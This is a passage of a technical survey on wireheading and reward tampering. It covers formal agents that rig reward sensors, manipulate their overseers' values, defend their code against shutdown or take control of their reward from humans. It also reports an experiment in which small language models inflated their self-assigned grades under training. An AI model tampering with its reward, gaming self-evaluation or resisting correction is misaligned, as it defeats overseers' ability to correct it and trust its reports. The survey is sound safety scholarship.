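*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains that indifference methods need only simple changes to the reward, so they could work even if the reward were too complex for people to understand. The indifference should also persist if the agent became much more capable than the people in charge of it.

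An indifferent agent has no reason to help change its utility function. It might dismantle the machinery that delivers the signal for the change if it needs the parts, or build other agents without that machinery. It would also give up any amount of utility under the new function for a tiny gain under the old one. For example, it would make the new function impossible to satisfy if doing so gained it 0.01 under the old one.

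### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter combine value learning with ordinary rewards in what they call value reinforcement learning. Somebody, such as the agent's owner, knows the true utility function and sends a reward equal to the utility of the current state. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about that function, but if it has tampered with its sensor, this reward may differ from the one sent.

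The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* covers what will happen: *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. *C* covers what is valuable: *C*(*u*) is the prior probability that *u* is the true utility function, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total prior probability of the candidates that give state *s* a utility of *r*. Once the agent receives a reward, it rules out every candidate that disagrees with it:

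*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*) if *u*(*s*) = *r*, and 0 otherwise

The value of an action is then

V(*a*) = Σ(*s*, *r*, *u*) *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) × *u*(*s*)

Suppose a cleaning robot can sweep but can't mop. It assigns 50% probability to each of two candidate utility functions. A swept floor is worth 0.4 under the first, in which the owner wants the floor mopped, and 1.0 under the second. The robot can sweep and wait for the owner's rating, or sweep and rig its sensor to report 1.0.

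| | Honest evidence | Tampered evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | 0.4 or 1.0, equally likely | 1.0 |
| Expected later belief in the easier function | 50% | 100% |
| Value | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7 | 1.0 |

Without restrictions, the robot tampers with its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent always ranks actions as a reward maximiser would. This is because the candidate utility functions consistent with a reward of *r* all give the state a utility of *r*, so their average is also *r*.

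They therefore allow only actions that are consistency-preserving. For every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to, it must be true that

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

The probability the agent assigns to receiving each reward must equal the probability its beliefs about value give to that reward being correct. Honest sweeping meets this condition because both probabilities are 50% for each reward. Tampering fails because the robot is certain to receive 1.0, but its prior gives that reward only a 50% probability of being correct.

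An action that passes this test can't change the agent's average belief in any candidate:

*C*(*u*) = Σ(*r*) *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*)

This is closely related to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. It rules out the tampering in the table because the expected belief in the easier function would move from 50% to 100%. The main theorem follows by substituting the equation into the formula for value. For every permitted action,

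V(*a*) = Σ(*s*, *u*) *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*)

The reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it and can only gain by reaching states that have high utility under its prior beliefs.

The robot sweeps in either case, but tampering can also change what an agent does in the world. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1. Only the function that scores losing as +1 fits this evidence, so the agent values this plan at 1. Under the restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

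They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, which left the sensor intact under most settings.

### What the restriction leaves open

The test concerns average beliefs, so it can miss a sensor that misleads the agent without favouring either candidate. Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor swaps the two ratings, reporting 1.0 when the owner sends 0.4 and 0.4 when the owner sends 1.0. Each report still has a probability of 50%, so swapping passes the test, yet the robot always draws the wrong conclusion. The robot has no incentive to swap the ratings, because doing so is worth 0.7, the same as honest sweeping. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't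 tamper with its sensor unless it has a reason to. They expect accidental tampering to be rare, since tampering normally takes deliberate effort.

The proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, so the agent never gets to use what it learns. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions for later work, but they explain that simply building an agent to maximise the theorem's formula wouldn't work. An agent that never updated *C* would learn nothing, and one that updated *C* after each reward but always planned with the current *C* would try to stop its later selves from learning, like the agent in the first row of the cake table.

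The designers also have to supply a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions whenever the sensor works. One suggestion is to find a few states where the sensor certainly works and derive the prior from the rewards the agent predicts there. In the simulation, with ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. Everitt and Hutter don't know how well this would work with approximate beliefs or infinitely many candidates.

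The choice of candidate utility functions matters too. One candidate is "whatever the sensor reports", which fits every reward the agent could receive, tampered or not. Theorem 22 excludes it by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the sensor, but this assumption may be hard to enforce. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this candidate may do no harm if its prior probability is small enough.

### Changing the people who give the rewards

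The robot could also leave its sensor alone and change its owner's values, so that she is genuinely delighted with a swept floor. Everitt and Hutter's restriction would forbid this if the robot predicted the effect, because it would again be certain of receiving 1.0. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tries to measure the change in people's values directly.

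His agent calculates the value of its past actions' results and adds these values to its observations. It then learns a model that predicts them, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. This lets an agent with limited computing power learn from experience how extra resources would help, without simulating a more powerful version of itself.

The values come from simulated humans, who imagine a history and rate it. If the ratings keep up with people's changing values, the agent has an incentive to make people easier to please. As in Hibbard's earlier remedy, that incentive disappears if all the ratings come from people at one moment. But the agent's definition also includes a rule that moves this moment forward over time, and the agent might delete that rule because it conflicts with its current values.

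He lets the ratings keep up, but gives a value of 0 to any past action that made people easier to please. To detect such actions, he compares two ratings of the same events:

δ(*n*) = rating by people at step *n* − rating by people just before the action

He offers three versions of the test. The strictest rejects an action if δ is ever positive. The second rejects it only if the average δ is positive, and the third does the same but gives later steps more weight. Suppose δ is −0.2, 0 and +0.1 over the three steps after an action. The strictest version rejects the action because the last value is positive. The average version accepts it, since the values sum to −0.1. The weighted version rejects it, since 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.1 = +0.1.

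Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would work. The agent learns from past actions that scored 0, and whether it avoids similar actions in future depends on how well its model generalises. He suggests estimating the probability that it will. The test could also reject actions most people would welcome. If the agent helped cure someone's depression, she might rate the same events more highly afterwards, and the test would count the cure as corruption.

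The selection rule is also a concern because picking the action with the highest predicted output of the agent's own value calculation is close to following the future-output rule. In Hibbard's equations, the calculation always runs as defined, but a built version that read the values from memory it could alter might have the same motive to tamper as the machine that rewired its chip.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

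*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is more pessimistic, and its argument centres on the candidate utility function "whatever the sensor reports". It argues that an agent that has to learn its goal from its observations can never distinguish what the sensor reports from what the report refers to.

Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

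- The distant hypothesis: the reward is the number on the box.
- The near hypothesis: the reward is the number that the camera sends.

The agent can test the distant and near hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If it receives a reward of 1, the distant hypothesis is wrong. No experiment can refute the near hypothesis, because the agent always receives the reward that was sent.

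The argument that an advanced agent would run this test, and then take control of its reward, needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distant hypothesis.
- Testing the two hypotheses is cheap according to both of them.
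- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Even a very small suspicion that the near hypothesis is true can make the test worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and has 1,000 steps left. Preparing the paper takes one step and earns nothing. If the near hypothesis is true, the agent then gains an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, or 399.6 in total. The test is therefore worthwhile if the near hypothesis has a probability above 0.6/399.6, or about 0.15%. An agent with only two steps left could gain at most 0.4, so it would never run the test. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues include making the agent short-sighted, or myopic, among the remedies they discuss.

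The assumptions about achievements and opponents extend the argument from what the agent would try to do to what would happen. If some series of actions would secure the reward permanently, the agent will probably find it, and people will probably fail to stop the agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that the agent would outcompete humans for resources such as energy, leaving them unable to grow food.

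### Objections and replies

Critics objected online, much as Tyler had objected to Welch, that an agent can understand how to get more reward without wanting it. On this view, training with rewards might produce an agent that cares about the magic box or something else rather than reward.

Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, must work out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. He argued that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere, and would find that it works. The reply shows that a good general learner must be able to pursue reward. It is less convincing as an argument that the agent will pursue reward everywhere, because someone who tries hard to score points in a game doesn't necessarily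 care about points outside it.

One of the critics nevertheless expected the agent to seize control of the reward, because an agent that doesn't value reward might still want to stop its trainers from using rewards to change its values. The two sides therefore disagree more about why the agent would interfere than about whether it would. The motive matters because an agent that only wants to protect its values could switch the rewards off, whereas a reward maximiser would set them to the maximum and guard them. This critic also doubted that the six assumptions were enough to establish the catastrophe.

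Cohen accepts that some of the assumptions can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably strongly favour the distant hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than a theory about a computer somewhere that stores the result. He doubts that this helps with agents that have to deal with the real world. He has also designed a myopic agent that shares a sealed room with its human operator until the task ends, which might make it possible to prove that the agent can't take control of its reward. In a later essay, he considered a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. He gave a 10% chance that every one of their agents would violate at least one assumption, and described his estimates as deliberately optimistic.

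He also noticed an overlooked exception to the original argument. If an agent knows that it will never see another reward, it can't run the test, so it has to act on both hypotheses. It could put the paper in front of the camera and guard it, while also making the world better so that the number on the box rises. A capable enough agent may be able to satisfy both hypotheses almost completely.

Everitt's 2018 thesis describes a more flexible agent of this kind. The agent works out what rewards it would have received under a fixed policy that its designers know to be safe, and it learns about its goal only from those hypothetical rewards. Tampering with its real rewards doesn't change the hypothetical ones, so it gains nothing by trying to steer the evidence. But once it stops following the safe policy to do something useful, it may permanently lose the chance to learn some of what its designers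 want.

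## Agents whose own hardware belongs to the environment

A value learner may receive false evidence, but its environment cannot rewrite its learning program. A real machine, however, stores and runs its program on hardware that a technician, a power surge or the machine's own arm can alter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they are separate from the world they act on. An embedded agent is made of parts, so it can improve itself or break.

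### The survival agent

In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau move the agent's code into the environment, which can read and overwrite it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the proposal. An infinitely fast device outside the environment executes that code, so the environment can change what the agent computes but can't make it run out of time.

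They introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 at every other step. They state (Statement 5) that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 leaves the code unchanged, while action 0 makes the environment delete the code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it won't notice if action 0 later becomes harmless.

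Suppose the agent is 95% sure that action 0 deletes it for one step, and sees a 5% chance that action 0 instead opens a shelter and adds 15 steps to its life. Trying action 0 loses 0.95 steps on average and gains 0.75, so the agent sticks to action 1. If both hypotheses predict the same results for action 1, the agent never gets evidence that could change its mind.

According to Statement 6, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under certain conditions. The agent must know the true environment, and its program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The box must also leave room in the observation for a true copy of what the inner environment sent, so that the agent can falsify its reward and still see that information.

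While its code is intact, the agent sets the box to report the maximum reward, 1. If the simpleton replaces the agent, the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which Ring and Orseau defined as 1 exactly when the code is intact. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

A wireheaded agent that already has the maximum reward still has to keep it, so it may not be as harmless as people sometimes imagine. When Ring and Orseau discuss how a goal-seeking agent could find a safe place to use the delusion box, they mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats.

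### How far the special case generalises

Ring and Orseau believe that real reinforcement-learning agents with access to a delusion box would, in reasonable circumstances, also behave like survival agents. This conclusion depends mostly on the simpleton, the program that would replace the agent's code. If the only possible replacement were a program that kept the box's reward at 1, the reward would continue whether or not the original code survived, and only the survival agent would have a reason to defend its code.

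The reinforcement-learning agent and the survival agent also differ on upgrades. Suppose the original code has a 99% chance of getting through each step undamaged, and a security patch would raise this to 99.9%. Over the next 100 steps, the reinforcement-learning agent expects about 63 steps of reward without the patch and 95 with it, so it installs the patch. The survival agent refuses because it gets no reward once its code differs from the original.

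The reinforcement-learning agent protects its reward and whatever keeps the reward coming, which may or may not include its present code. It may therefore resist being switched off, since that would stop the reward.

The statement also applies only to an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way. But Statement 5 gives a reason to doubt this. Its proof uses a technique first applied to AIXI, and an agent that stops exploring may never learn what the optimal agent knows.

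A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it has to look at the world to avoid threats, but looking leads to prediction errors, which it also wants to avoid. According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent. It needs intact code to learn, but intact code isn't enough, since an agent locked in an empty vault might survive indefinitely and learn nothing.

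In this model, the environment can overwrite the code that contains both the evaluator and the selector. Replacing that code with the simpleton, which has neither, removes both at once. The reward comes from outside the agent, and the optimal agent values its own judgement only as a means of operating the box.

### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), takes a smaller step by letting the environment read the agent's code but not change it. The environment can then reward an agent for having a particular program, which makes possible what Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit. As the Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent can get an extremely high reward by modifying itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action.

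A utility maximiser accepts the offer because no other option gives it as much utility. Once it has accepted, it can't act differently, even if it misunderstood the offer. Suppose an agent gets 0.6 per step and has 100 steps left. A genuine offer gives 1 per step, and a false one gives nothing. Accepting is worth 100 times the probability that the offer is genuine, and refusing is worth 60, so the agent accepts if it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine.

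The same reward maximiser would thus destroy its evaluator and selector here but defend them under the conditions of Statement 6. Its goal doesn't change, but the gambit rewards it for losing its judgement, while in the other environment that loss would stop its reward.

### When the environment also runs the agent

AIXI keeps a perfect record of its history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, let the environment alter that record, and found that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. To see why, suppose a robot has to pass one door and enter a second, identical one, but its memory is wiped in between. If it always enters, it ends up in the wrong room, and if it always walks past, it enters neither. If it tosses a fair coin at each door, it succeeds a quarter of the time.

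Orseau adds in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an agent would generally find it difficult to notice such changes to its memory. This is a problem for Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which scores complete histories, because even a perfectly secure utility function can be applied to a false history.

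In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) make the agent fully part of its environment in two stages. In the first stage, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, but an outside device still runs the code. They point out that no reinforcement-learning agent can then do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

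In the second stage, the outside device disappears and the environment runs the agent. The best agent is the starting program π₁, of at most *l* bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ × *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the agent's state at step *t*, including its code and memory. The environment produces that state next with probability ρ, and γₜ is the weight given to utility at step *t*. The limit *l* is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, because the environment may later make the agent larger or smaller.

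The formula for an agent whose hardware belongs to the environment maximises only once, over the programs that could be installed at the start, whereas AIXI's formula maximises at every future step. The rest of the embedded agent's formula is a prediction of what the environment will do. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that sets the starting program, such as the programmers, makes a genuine choice.

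In this definition, the evaluator and the selector therefore both belong to whoever picks the program. Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not contain the utility function in any form, as was also true of the cleaning robot with a lookup table. But a program may include an evaluator if it is worth the computing time. Suppose a robot that plans every move earns 9 per move and takes three minutes per move, while a robot with a fixed rule earns 5 per move and takes one minute. In an hour, the planner earns 180 and the fixed rule earns 300. If a faster chip cut the planning time to a minute and a half, the planner would earn 360 and be the better choice.

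The line between agent and environment can also disappear. In one example, the world is a grid of cells that follows simple rules, like Conway's Game of Life, and the agent starts as a square patch of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch has to avoid them. The agent and its heart may drift away from the original square. The notation for the agent's state then labels only the part of the world that the utility function depends on.

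This framework doesn't settle whether the agent wireheads, which still depends on whether *u* refers to the floor or to a score in memory.

The framework is also hard to use. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, which represents our universe. Hibbard points out that the framework offers no way to calculate ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter think the theory captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, since it assumes so little. In the MIRI interview, Orseau answered the general complaint about difficulty by blaming the real world rather than the framework. He also thought the traditional framework quite safe for an agent whose brain never breaks, ages or responds to drugs or heat. Such an agent can still predict that a falling anvil would destroy its body,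 as long as its body is part of the environment.

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference by ranking starting programs from outside, regardless of how those programs reason about themselves. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) ask how such a program could judge its own successors. Their agents approve a change only if they can find a suitable proof about it. The abstract of this MIRI working paper describes two ways this can go wrong, neither of which requires the agent to want a higher score. An agent that trusts its successors too easily may put off an important task forever, because at every step it can prove that a later version will do it. An agent with stricter standards may be unable to justify even obviously safe changes.

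### Which parts the agent can reach

Majha and colleagues work more gradually. They start with AIXI and put one part after another within the agent's reach, which gives six ways to wirehead.

| Part within reach | What the agent does to it | When a reward maximiser may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replaces it with the maximum | Always |
| Reward function | Gives every state the maximum reward | Always |
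| Observation signal | Replaces it with the most rewarding observation | If rewards depend on observations |
| Observation function | Makes every state produce that observation | If rewards depend on observations |
| Stored belief | Overwrites it with the most rewarding belief | If rewards depend on beliefs |
| Belief-updating routine | Treats every observation as evidence for that belief | If rewards depend on beliefs |

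The order of the routes in the table shows how a fix can move the problem elsewhere. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If the designer scores its beliefs instead, closing its eyes no longer helps, but it may be able to edit the stored belief. Majha and colleagues leave open whether a robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have any reason to do this. Their experiments covered the first four routes but neither of the two that go through beliefs.

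In the table, "always" applies to an agent that maximises the rewards it will receive, not to one that scores the future with its current reward function.

None of the six routes affects the selector. The agent's policy stays outside the environment, which is why Majha and colleagues call these agents partially embedded. Their classification therefore can't cover an agent that damages its own ability to choose, as in the Simpleton Gambit.

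Under one definition, an embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if it chooses to behave differently from a dualistic agent, which can't reach its own parts. Taken literally, this is too broad. It would include a robot that replaced its own failing memory chip, which a dualistic robot couldn't do, even if the robot's only aim was to keep the floor clean.

### Reasoning about one's own output

Updateless decision theory, a different approach created mainly by Wei Dai, came up in the 2011 online discussion of Dewey's paper. Suppose an agent knows its own source code, A, and the source code of a program, W, that computes the entire world. It looks for provable statements of the form "if A outputs *a*, then W outputs *w*", and gives the output that leads to the best *w*. If it isn't sure which program the world is, it averages over the possibilities.

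A cleaning robot of this kind might prove three statements about the next hour:

- If A outputs "sweep", the floor is clean for 50 minutes.
- If A outputs "tape over the sensor", the floor is clean for 5 minutes.
- If A outputs "melt the processor for scrap", the floor is clean for 5 minutes.

The robot sweeps. Nobody has to tell it where it is in the world, because W contains a copy of A wherever the robot's processor is running it, and the proofs take account of what that copy does and what happens once it stops running. AIXI lacks this ability.

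Defenders of the approach claimed that it also prevents self-deception, because the agent's utility depends on the state of the universe and not on its experiences, so deceiving itself wouldn't increase its utility. Tyler objected that all our knowledge of the world comes through our senses. He wanted mathematics showing that an agent could learn a great deal about its own workings and still believe that it was maximising something outside itself. One defender offered himself as an example, since he understood a little about how he worked and didn't want to wirehead. By the end of June, Tyler had concluded that these decision theories have no effect on the wirehead problem.

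He seems to be right that the decision theory by itself does not prevent wireheading. If we give the same robot a utility function that reads the score in its memory, it will prove that overwriting the score leads to a score of a million, and overwrite it. The first version avoids wireheading because its utility function depends on the floor, and Hibbard's agents also have a utility function of this kind. Updateless reasoning adds protection against accidents, because the agent can foresee how changes to its hardware would affect the world.

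Tyler's point about the senses is weaker, because Hibbard knows his dogs only through his senses and still cares about the dogs themselves. But the designer still has to find the floor in the world-program.

The theory was also incomplete, because participants knew of algorithms that could reach a specified utility or guarantee a minimum, but none that could maximise utility in this setting. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) still finds no satisfactory version and notes that the best current proposals need exponential time.

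### Recent results on universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter call the version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions joint AIXI. If an adversary chooses its actions, this can stop joint AIXI from reliably learning even that its percepts copy its actions. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses about the environment, and its choice of actions doesn't change the weights of those hypotheses. In joint AIXI, each action does change the weights, so a strange series of actions can lower the weight of a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly.

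Wyeth and Hutter also prove that, if the universal distribution's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs never produce another symbol. For example, if the next percept has a 30% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 0, rescaling changes these to 75% and 25%. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, though this is an open problem. Neither this nor their earlier result shows how well joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions.

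They are more enthusiastic about reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle can answer at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. Reflective AIXI is therefore no more complex than the environments it considers, and it can learn about a world that contains agents like itself. A program can also approximate it increasingly well, given enough time. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

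Wyeth combines these ideas in self-reflective AIXI, which uses the oracle to predict its own actions and percepts together, and plans only one step ahead. One problem he wants it to solve involves a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms because it always plans to behave properly next time.

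Suppose working properly in such a room is worth 10, working elsewhere is worth 4, and the radiation has a 40% chance of making the robot do damage worth −20. AIXI assumes it will choose well once inside, so it values entering at 10. An agent that predicts its own actions values entering at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it works elsewhere.

Wyeth argues that self-reflective AIXI learns to make such predictions correctly if the environment, its policy and the corruption are all computable with the oracle's help, and if the corruption always leaves a fixed minimum chance of every action. Its estimates of each action's value then converge to the true values, taking the corruption into account. He calls the examples contrived. The minimum chance of every action also forces the agent to keep exploring.

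An agent that predicts its own actions can also distrust itself without good reason. Wyeth's example is an excellent swimmer who wants to get to another island but could choose to sink once in the water. If reaching the island is worth 10, staying is worth 5 and drowning is worth −100, the agent jumps in only if it is more than about 95% sure that it will swim. If it is 90% sure, it stays on the shore and never learns whether it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, and would then do so.

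Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices would be nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't expect to take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The swimmer example suggests how an agent could underestimate such an action. If the swimmer is almost certain that it will stay on the shore, jumping would contradict what it believes about itself, and it might lose confidence that it would go on to swim.

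All of these agents have unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a computable universe could have. Wyeth acknowledges the risk of constructing a "theory of nothing". *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as a computation simulated by a universal environment, which is closer to Orseau and Ring's view. It measures an agent's capabilities by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its inputs and outputs. By this measure, a machine with an evaluator and a machine without one are equally capable if they behave identically.

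Self-reflective AIXI still receives its reward as part of its percept, so it has the same reason as AIXI to take control of the reward channel. But unlike AIXI, it could learn that scrambling its own ratings would make it act badly, and so leave them alone.

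## Language models that grade themselves, and what reward does in training

If trainers ask a language model to grade its own answers and then use the grade as its reward, the model can control its reward without touching any hardware. Some training methods already rely on a model's judgement of its own work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and trainers use the criticism to produce training data. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, worked out when an agent that grades itself does best by tampering, then trained two models to see whether they would inflate their grades.

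### When tampering beats the task

Their agent receives a reward that depends only on its observations, while its designers care about the true state of the world. A task action can change the observations only by changing the world. A tampering action changes them directly, like taping a photograph over the puppy robot's lens. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma needs three assumptions:

- Tampering earns an average reward of 1, whatever state the world is in.
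- No task action earns more than *c* on average, where *c* is less than 1.
- The agent can tamper in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No agent can earn more, because 1 is the maximum reward. If the agent instead starts with a task action, it earns at most *c* on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, however well it acts later. Tampering first is therefore better by at least

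1/(1 − γ) − *c* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *c*

which is always positive. With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, tampering first is worth 10 and doing the task first is worth at most 9.6.

The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it holds even for an agent that cares only about its next reward. Short-sightedness can restrain the agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, because that agent gives up some reward while it prepares to tamper, but here the agent loses no reward by tampering. The assumptions also rule out side effects like the death that would deter Hutter's robot from "drugs", since tampering must keep earning 1 at every later step.

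A model that grades itself meets these assumptions almost by construction. Each action is an answer plus a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The model can always give itself a 1, even for nonsense, whereas a model that grades honestly and sometimes makes mistakes will average less. The lemma describes the policy that maximises reward, but training might not produce that policy.

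### Training two models

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run used one of three conditions and lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

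| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external check of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An external check of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade should come from the link between grade and reward.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If the average is 0.7 and the model gives itself a 1, the difference is +0.3, and the algorithm makes that answer and that grade more likely. If the model gives itself a 0.5, the difference is −0.2, and the algorithm makes both less likely.

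On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 with external rewards. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On this task, inflation reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward.

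More than half of the inflation therefore appeared without any incentive to inflate grades. Some of the remaining 0.37 may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. If models in the Honest condition summarised about as well as Llama did with external rewards, their average grade was about 0.75. Linking the grade to the reward would then have raised grades by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15. A drop in accuracy isn't surprising, because the Selfgrade condition doesn't reward good summaries.

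Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task like summarising makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. But no grade can exceed 1, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right can't show inflation above 0.20. Some of the difference between tasks may therefore reflect how hard they were.

Mistral inflated its grades under Selfgrade but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. The more likely explanation seems to be that it could already do single-digit arithmetic and that training did little to change that. Africa and Ting instead take the result as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers added nothing to the reward in this condition.

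The experiment shows that separating the grade from the reward removes the extra inflation in two small models on three simple tasks, but not that either model planned to obtain reward. REINFORCE makes high grades more common whether or not the model has learned that grades produce reward, much as the table robot taped over its sensor without predicting how the readings would change. To find out whether a model gives high grades *because* they earn reward, one would have to change what it believes about the reward and see whether its grades change too.

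Africa and Ting also warn that the separation might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

### Turner's thesis

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) distinguishes being shaped by reward from wanting reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to algorithms, such as REINFORCE, that adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world.

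Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. Those computations probably concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never acted *in order to* have the button pressed, so the training has no such motive to strengthen. Turner compares this with a robot that works in a blue room, which nobody expects to end up wanting blue walls even though all its successes happen near them.

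Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for agents that want something that always accompanies reward as for agents that want reward itself. This is his reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select for agents that want it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, a robot that wants red objects does just as well as one that wants reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things.

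He also expects an intelligent agent to avoid wireheading once it has other goals, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses to rewrite its utility function. A robot that cares about rubbish wouldn't press its own reward button, because that would train it to press buttons instead.

Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, and there were a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no reason to think that trained agents converge on AIXI as they improve.

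### Where the thesis is weakest

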